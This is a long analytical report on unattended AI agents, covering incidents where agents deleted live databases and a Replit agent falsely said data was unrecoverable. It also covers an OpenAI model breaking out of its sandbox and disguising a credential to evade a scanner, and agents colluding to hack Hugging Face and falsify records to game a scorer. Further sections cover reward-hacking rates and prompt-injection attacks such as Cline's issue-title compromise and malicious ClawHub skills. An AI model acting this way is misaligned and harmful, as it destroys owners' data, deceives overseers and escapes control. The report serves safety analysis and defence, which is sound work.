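Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that by October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. Comparing this directly with the August figure is misleading because that one was per workday. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about eight per working day. The October figure equals about 46 hours of agent work per calendar day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. At peak times, two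 thirds of researchers ran four or more.

At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The top tenth used at least $23,000.

People still chose the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The agents also needed help with longer jobs. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Without that help, the agents might have failed at many of them.

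Ideas still came mainly from people too, though this may be changing. Researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its core ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

More agent activity doesn't produce an equal increase in progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, in which employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. The two figures cover different periods, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But researchers who program faster also end up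 waiting for experiments, computing power or decisions, which don't speed up as much as the programming does.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Someone also has to check what the agents produce. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the pull requests they reviewed that had passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, for poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions. If that rate held generally, an agent that scored 80% on the benchmark would produce acceptable work on about 40% of the issues.

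SWE-bench checks whether a fix works, but not how easy the code will be to maintain over the following years. A fix that copies the same 30 lines into four files can pass every test, but a programmer who later needs to change those lines has to find and edit all four copies.

Reviewers also spend time on work they reject. Suppose a maintainer takes 15 minutes to review each pull request and rejects half of them. Ten requests take two and a half hours and yield five usable changes, or half an hour of review for each. If the agent doubles its output without improving its quality, review takes five hours. The agent's owner may see only the finished requests, not the review time, particularly on a public project where volunteers do the reviewing.

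Merge rates are hard to interpret. Holloran merged 33 of the 36 pull requests from one run, but had also set the agents' priorities and written their instructions. At Vercel, an agent now reviews and merges most changes, so the merge rate there partly measures how often one model approves code that another may have written. A better test would be to count how many merged changes cause faults or have to be reversed over the following several months.

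### Why don't small errors ruin every long job?

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the job. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at almost two thirds of 100-step jobs. The table also shows that raising this rate to 99.9% lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. This effect may partly explain why time horizons have grown so quickly.

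Most errors don't ruin a job, so many coding agents that make hundreds of tool calls finish, even though this calculation implies they hardly ever should. The agent repairing the shop's discount first edited the wrong file, but a failed test exposed the mistake and the job still succeeded.

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps, but notices and fixes 90% of its errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Fixing errors helps as much here as using a model that makes one tenth as many. The rate of uncorrected errors therefore matters most, and it depends on the feedback the agent gets as well as on the model.

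Misunderstanding the request at the start is much harder to repair than a failed test. All the agent's later steps can be correct and the result will still be wrong. The steps are also no longer independent, since each one builds on the same misunderstanding. The agent's own tests may share this misunderstanding, as in the failed repairs that Lin and colleagues studied.

Agents can also notice a problem and still not fix it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes experiments in which a team centred at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars in credits and no access to the original results. The papers' human authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them.

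The agents had used AI tools to review their drafts, and those reviews found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction, even though both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Extra days would therefore probably not have helped. Two papers are a small sample, and the human experts knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

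An agent can't repair a mistake if the action is irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. If such calls were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one, but in practice they cluster in certain jobs. An agent editing code in a sandbox may never make one, while an agent answering the shop's customers makes one with every reply. The pessimistic calculation therefore applies in full to the second agent. At 99% accuracy, 100 replies have a 63% chance of including at least one bad email.

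## What harm do unattended agents do by mistake or on their own initiative?

A bad email is a small loss compared with what some agents have done. They have deleted company databases, published work that their owners wanted to keep private and broken into another company's servers, all without an attacker directing them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

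- **Overeager action:** the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve.
- **Honest mistake:** the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared system as a test system.
- **Prompt injection:** text planted in a file or web page redirects the agent to an attacker's purpose.
- **Misaligned model:** the agent pursues a goal of its own.

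Prompt injection needs an outsider, while overeagerness, mistakes and misalignment can cause harm on a job that no attacker has touched.

Agents can take the same harmful action for different reasons. An agent might delete a folder because it was in the way, because the agent mistook it for a temporary one, or because it held evidence of cheating. Anthropic points out that blocking the deletion works in every case. Preventing the next one is harder because the right fix depends on the cause. Clear labels, for example, only help if the agent confused test systems with live ones.

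### Why overeager actions are hard to spot

In one case from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Someone reading that transcript would find little to object to. Listing the branches and using a pattern to find the old ones are reasonable steps, and deleting them is roughly what the user asked for. The only problem is that the agent lacked permission to delete branches on the server, where colleagues may have stored work. Unlike a failed test, missing permission leaves no error message in the transcript.

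Several other cases in the log began with an obstacle. One agent hit a login error and started searching the computer's settings for other credentials that might work. When a safety check blocked the release of a new software version, another agent tried again with the check turned off. In another case Anthropic describes, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

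Working around obstacles also makes coding agents useful. The agent that repaired the shop's discount did so by treating a failed test as a problem to solve. But an "access denied" error often reflects a decision somebody made, and it reaches the model as text in the transcript, just as a failed test does. The agent has to work out from context whether to get around an error or respect it.

Overeager actions can also affect many systems at once. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. A person would probably hesitate before shutting down so many pods, but an agent can do it with a command about as long as one for a much smaller shutdown.

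In a third case that the reviewer stopped, someone had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role that allowed this but also gave full control of the entire cloud account.

### Two databases deleted

The closest match to the login-error case outside the AI companies is a loss that Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, described publicly in April 2026. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem during a routine job in a test environment. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups with it, so one command deleted both.

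The most recent separate backup was about three months old, but Railway later recovered the lost data. Nobody disputes that the agent deleted the database, but Crane and Railway disagree about who is to blame. Crane criticised Cursor for its safeguards and Railway for issuing keys with such broad powers and deleting the volume without asking for confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the company had carried out a properly authenticated request, though it also changed its system so that deletions made this way no longer take effect immediately.

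In the best-known case from 2025, a coding agent violated a direct instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent part of July building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent could still write to the live database because Replit did not yet separate it from the development version. It ran a command that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

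The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, its false statement could have done more damage than the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Many news reports repeated the agent's claim that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of an earlier action is newly generated text and poor evidence of what caused the action.

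### Honest mistakes

Unlike an overeager agent, which correctly identifies what it is deleting, an agent that makes an honest mistake has the facts wrong. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to somebody else. The shop's refund to customer 1074 instead of 1047 would be the same kind of error.

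A single wrong fact can cause serious damage when a tool acts on many things at once. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a second website onto the same cloud account. They used Terraform, which creates and removes cloud systems according to a state file, its record of what exists. Grigorev had left the state file on an old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began creating duplicate systems.

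Grigorev stopped the process, asked Claude to remove the duplicates and supplied the missing file, which described the real platform. Claude started using that file, then proposed removing everything through Terraform because this would be cleaner than deleting the items one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and didn't intervene. The command destroyed the course platform, its database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

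Amazon's support staff found a copy of the data that Grigorev could not see from the account, and restored it about a day later. Nobody disputes this version of events, in which Grigorev mostly blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent. He was watching and could have objected to the proposal, which was reasonable if the file described only duplicates, but neither he nor Claude checked whether it did.

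All three losses happened while the owner was using the agent, and in each case carefully reviewing a single command before approving it would have prevented the damage. Grigorev's case suggests that a review would not have been enough if the reviewer shared the agent's misunderstanding.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Two OpenAI cases from the summer of 2026 make it harder to say that misaligned models are not seen in practice. When Anthropic listed its four causes, it wrote that it did not currently see any.

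OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significantly better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to open a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to keep it offline, and then published the result.

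OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Claude Opus 4.7 submitted during another company's test. The leak did no obvious harm, and the contest arguably benefited. If the model had published customer data instead, closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective.

In the second example, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner would miss it, and openly told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concludes that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole leads to an outcome nobody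 would approve.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that can pause a run and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole run, not just the latest action. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

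Some of those judgements look lenient. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to colleagues. In another, when a system froze, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The low severity was partly due to luck, because the command timed out before it took effect.

OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The day before, a security alert had led it to a much larger problem among agents it was testing elsewhere in the company.

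### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a piece of software and specifies a weakness that the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The agents were meant to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave notes for each other through a shared service for installing software, and it became a message board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

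OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that were low on budget to give up their own chance of passing so they could collect information for the group.

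After gaining internet access, the agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had accidentally made public. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

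Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title as METR's report that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and would have accepted the flags they already had, so the whole operation gained them nothing.

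These models write out their reasoning before acting, and the investigators could read it. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One held back because it had no permission to harm real systems, but when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and continued. A small minority of agents refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

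"Misaligned" describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face better than "overeager" does, and OpenAI uses the term. An overeager agent goes too far on behalf of a user, but no user wanted this attack, and many of the agents wrote as much. Still, the phrase "a goal of its own" suggests more independence than the records show. The agents were trying to get passing marks, a goal that training had given them. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. The agents also adopted goals from each other, possibly because they had been trained to work in teams.

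Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom tried to deceive people. They worked hard to falsify records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain some false output. But the false output that the investigators noticed came from small, obvious tests of the method and was aimed at the scorer, though a person reading such a record would also be deceived.

**How good is the evidence?** OpenAI and METR agree on the main facts, though both accounts rest on OpenAI's data. Three investigators spent six days on the company's premises with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read most of them, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. They could not question the main model, an internal one to which OpenAI had blocked access. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report,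 but METR says that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI took out nothing important to the conclusions.

**Could OpenAI have stopped it?** Its staff had several chances to. One team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using such a board during an ExploitGym run, but the staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Evaluations paused after the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, then resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

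OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, after further work on the system. In June, an alert did reach the right people, but they let the run continue.

In response, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training sandboxes on 20 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. New training also rewards models for reporting that a task is broken and stopping. California has since sued the company over the attack.

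Restricting one model as a precaution does not necessarily slow a company down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August because of their possible hacking abilities, and the models' share of computing power fell by about 59% in a week. Other models received about 17% more computing power, which made up for most of the drop.

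An ordinary customer's agent is much less likely to attack the systems around it. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to do so fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. That is reassuring about the product, but it also means that much of the safety came from software around the model, which someone can leave out.

### How often do agents cheat?

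A break-in comes with no reliable count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. A test does, because the tester decides how often to run each model. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a weakness in how a task is scored instead of completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

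| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

The exact rates are less reliable. Twenty-five scenarios can't represent everything people ask agents to do, so a model that behaves well in all of them may still cheat in other situations. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and the Hugging Face agents spent days reasoning about how their test worked. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies, which is a potential conflict of interest.

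Cheating rates vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its rates are 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is almost three times Claude's rate in Gray Swan's test. Claude cheats far less than Grok or Gemini in both tests, but an owner can't use either to predict how often a particular agent will cheat at work.

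A single benchmark can produce an extreme result. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark. Measured rates also depend on how cheating is detected. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a model to search complete records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating, and treats its results as minimum estimates because the model can miss cases.

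Agents can also cheat on work tasks, which is harder to notice than a deleted database. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that the team first noticed the problem while giving agents freelance jobs. An agent asked for a 3D rendering might fake one with an image generator. The result looks finished, so the client may not find out until they try to use it. Mazeika says plain instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help.

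Poor test results can also stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. One shelved model is weak evidence of how a company usually acts.

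### What can incidents show?

Suppose that agents carry out N runs, that a fraction r of them cause serious harm, and that a fraction q of the harmful runs become public. The number of known incidents is then

K = N × r × q.

Three known losses could mean 300 actual losses in ten million runs if one in 100 becomes public, or 30 in 100,000 runs if one in ten does. The rate of harm is ten times higher in the second case, but the public would see the same three losses in both. All these numbers except the three are invented, because nobody has published good estimates of the number of runs or the share of losses that becomes public.

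Probably only a small fraction of incidents becomes public, and that fraction depends heavily on who happens to look. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on an obscure German-language wiki, where they shared answers to a research task. People had edited that wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. Outsiders could study the posts because the wiki keeps a public history. If the agents had used a private site, only OpenAI could have reported it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

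Companies also struggle to count such incidents in their own records. Anthropic collected only 52 real examples of overeager actions, because for each one Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to catch and label it.

Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs across all sessions. If the system flags one manual session in 1,000, a figure assumed here for illustration, then 6.3% of flagged sessions is about one in 16,000 of all manual sessions, plus any harmful sessions the system missed.

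The 700 agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack were at most a few per cent of those launched, but almost all the agents that had spent several hours on the message board joined in. The low figure fairly describes that week's evaluations, but the high figure is a better guide to what an agent will do once it meets a group of others breaking the rules.

A run of nights without a failure is weaker evidence that an agent is safe than it feels to the owner. Risk accumulates over nights as it does over the steps of a long job. If the risk of failure is p each night, the chance of n nights in a row without one falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 nights without a failure, an owner can therefore be fairly confident only that the nightly risk is below about 1%. At 1% a night, the chance of at least one failure over the next year would still be 97%.

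Incidents also don't show whether agents are more dangerous than people, because nobody knows how many such accidents either causes per thousand hours of work. People make similar mistakes. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, mistook one server for another and deleted data from the live database, and the company permanently lost about six hours of changes.

These cases are much better evidence of what makes a loss possible. At PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, the agent could delete live data, and in two of the three cases the same command also removed the automatic backups. An owner can check for both conditions without knowing N, r or q, and can keep one backup in an account that the agent can't reach.

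## How can outsiders take over an unattended agent?

The online shop's agent answers email, so outsiders can reach it without breaking into anything. If an email contains instructions to the agent, the agent may follow them, even though the sender has no authority over the shop. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection in 2022.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection works because the harness sends the model the owner's instructions, the tool descriptions and the customer's email together as one sequence of tokens. As Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

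Model companies label the parts of the input and train their models to give an owner's words more weight than an email's. But the labels are themselves input, and although training makes a model likely to respect them, nothing in the software forces it to. Strict mode can enforce the format of a call but not a rule that the model obey only the owner, because a call to issue_refund looks the same whether the shop's policy or a stranger's email led to it.

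The shop also can't tell its agent to ignore every request in an email, because the agent's job is to act on customers' requests, such as delivery to a new address. The agent has to judge which requests a customer is entitled to make.

A person watching might not notice the attack either. GitHub issues can contain comments that the web page doesn't display, but most agents receive the raw text. A maintainer, someone who helps run the project, can therefore see an ordinary bug report while their agent also receives hidden instructions.

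### What a theft requires

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and has a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If any one of them is missing, the theft fails. The agent could send the data out in an email, a public comment, or a request to a web address that the attacker controls.

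Other kinds of harm require an agent with fewer capabilities. For example, to obtain a false refund, an attacker only needs to email malicious instructions to an agent that reads email and can pay out money.

Always-on bots often have all three ingredients because their jobs require them. A bot that sorts GitHub issues reads whatever strangers post, holds an access key for the repository and replies in public. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that referred to Anthropic's version of such a bot in September 2026. A personal assistant can be attacked in even more ways. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists chat messages, web pages, documents, emails and add-ons. Outsiders can trigger many of these bots, so an attacker can keep trying when nobody is reading the logs.

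### How a GitHub issue led to a tampered release

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, set up a bot to sort new issues in its public repository. The bot ran Claude with shell access, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

The bot could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the workflow that published a new version every night, and that workflow held Cline's publishing keys. Anyone who took over the bot could tamper with the shared files to reach those keys, even though the bot didn't have them itself.

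Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the bot within 30 minutes. While replacing its keys, Cline deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

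The tampered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the intruder changed nothing else. However, the intruder could have used the same key to send a password stealer to the same people.

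Rizwan does not explain how the intruder got the key, but *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a prompt injection in the title of a GitHub issue.

### How common are such attacks?

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but agents can. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to use the agent for the attacker's benefit in some other way, and eight were attempts to make it give a false verdict, for example that an issue had already passed a check.

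That average is a poor guide to the risk to any particular project, because the attackers chose their targets. Nineteen of the attacks were in repositories belonging to six large technology companies, and Google's Gemini command-line agent alone received four. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so their writers had studied its configuration. Some of the attacks were probably tests by security researchers. The search left out attacks in plain view, so the true number is higher.

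On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so any agent that reads old issues can still come across them.

Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven kinds of attack on bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, using real but temporary repositories. Every provider's bot was vulnerable to at least one severe attack in the configurations they tested, though they had changed a setting on Google's bot to give it access to secrets when it handled outsiders' pull requests.

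In the most serious cases, the attacker added a configuration file to a pull request, and the harness loaded it as trusted instructions before the review began. Training a model to distrust strangers helps little here, because the harness presents the attacker's text as the owner's. Simulated tests missed most of these problems. Of 14 attacks that worked on the real systems, the best of three simulators wrongly predicted that ten would fail, and the other two were wrong about all 14.

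### The Trajectory Labs test and later attacks

The best-known comparison of commercial coding agents comes from Trajectory Labs, which tested Claude Code and Codex in the versions available on 17 July 2026. It used 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. Anthropic published the results:

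| Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models with no automatic reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without a reviewer, so the test shows very little about how much Claude's reviewer adds. With OpenAI's reviewer, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time, about two thirds less often than without it. That rate is still high for an agent that strangers can approach repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 45% chance of at least one success.

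Anthropic commissioned the test, but Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with the company. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before the results were published, so its figure may already have been out of date. Both companies have since released newer models. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension.

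A bigger limitation is that Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. None of the models in the table therefore faced an attack designed for it, whereas a determined attacker would keep adjusting until something worked. Even for these attacks, zero successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but ten runs of the same scenario are not. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

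Other people later designed attacks that did get through. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger, a prompt injection researcher, found one that works about 80% of the time by his own count. It hides the harmful step inside code that looks routine. In a few cases, the automatic reviewer blocked Claude's attempt to stop the harmful code. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack that worked on auto mode and Auto-review when the agents were checking someone else's software for security flaws. The attack's targets included Sonnet 5, one of the models with a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test.

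An agent is even more vulnerable when the attack arrives as its assignment. In July 2026, Singh, Yang and Chen published IssueTrojanBench, which assigns malicious GitHub issues to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that 66.5% of these issues got past every safeguard in 4,176 runs. This is probably partly because a malicious assignment doesn't conflict with what the user asked for, so neither the model nor a reviewer has a mismatch to detect.

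Attack success rates for similar products range from 0% to 80%, which suggests that the results depend on the attacker's skill and the type of job as much as on the agent. An owner therefore can't treat any single rate as the risk of leaving an agent running overnight.

### OpenClaw and its add-ons

OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, often has all three ingredients, but some of its early flaws didn't require prompt injection. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes one that let a malicious web page turn off the assistant's safety controls and run commands on the owner's computer. OpenClaw fixed it in late January 2026, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) describes another flaw, in which the approval screen could cut off a very long command, so an owner might approve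 a harmless beginning and also run a hidden ending.

OpenClaw says it received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical. Its founder argues that many reports just described an agent doing its job, and that OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent". That is a fair reply to complaints that the agent can run commands, but a poor one to prompt injection, because an agent with one trusted owner still reads emails and web pages written by other people.

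ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a later, more reassuring review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical. OpenClaw has fixed all those that needed action. The review was part of an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI supports OpenClaw and employs its founder.

The add-ons, called skills, have a worse record. They are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that owners download from a public registry named ClawHub. Because owners install skills themselves, an attacker who publishes a malicious one doesn't need another way to get text to the agent. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. The audit's count later rose to 824 as the registry grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a further investigation linked at least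 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. These skills stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish one, an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old.

Skills written by honest authors can be dangerous too, though mostly not because of their own bugs. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 200 skills that their software had flagged as possibly flawed, using a live agent that also read planted instructions. The agent carried out the planted command in 48.5% of cases, but the command reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. The agent's own shell had nearly always run the command before the skill started, so repairing every skill would leave most of the problem in place.

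ClawHub's automatic scanners don't reliably identify which skills are safe. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that three of them disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills. In a small sample, the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that human reviewers judged to deserve a closer look.

### Which defences can guarantee anything?

**Training the model** to resist these attacks requires the least work from the owner. The Trajectory Labs results suggest that it can be very effective, but it offers no guarantee, and how well it works varies by model. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools, four models never obeyed, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed eight. Owners are likely to choose a small, fast model for a bot that runs on every new issue, so the weakest models may read the most text from strangers.

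Resisting an attack can also leave the legitimate task undone. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items. An outsider who can't steal anything from such a bot may still be able to stop it from working.

**Screening what the agent reads.** Claude Code's auto mode checks web pages, files and tool results for signs of injection and adds a warning when it finds some. The model can still follow the injected instructions despite the warning, so screening reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. A simpler filter, which deletes all hidden comments before the agent reads an issue, stopped every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay.

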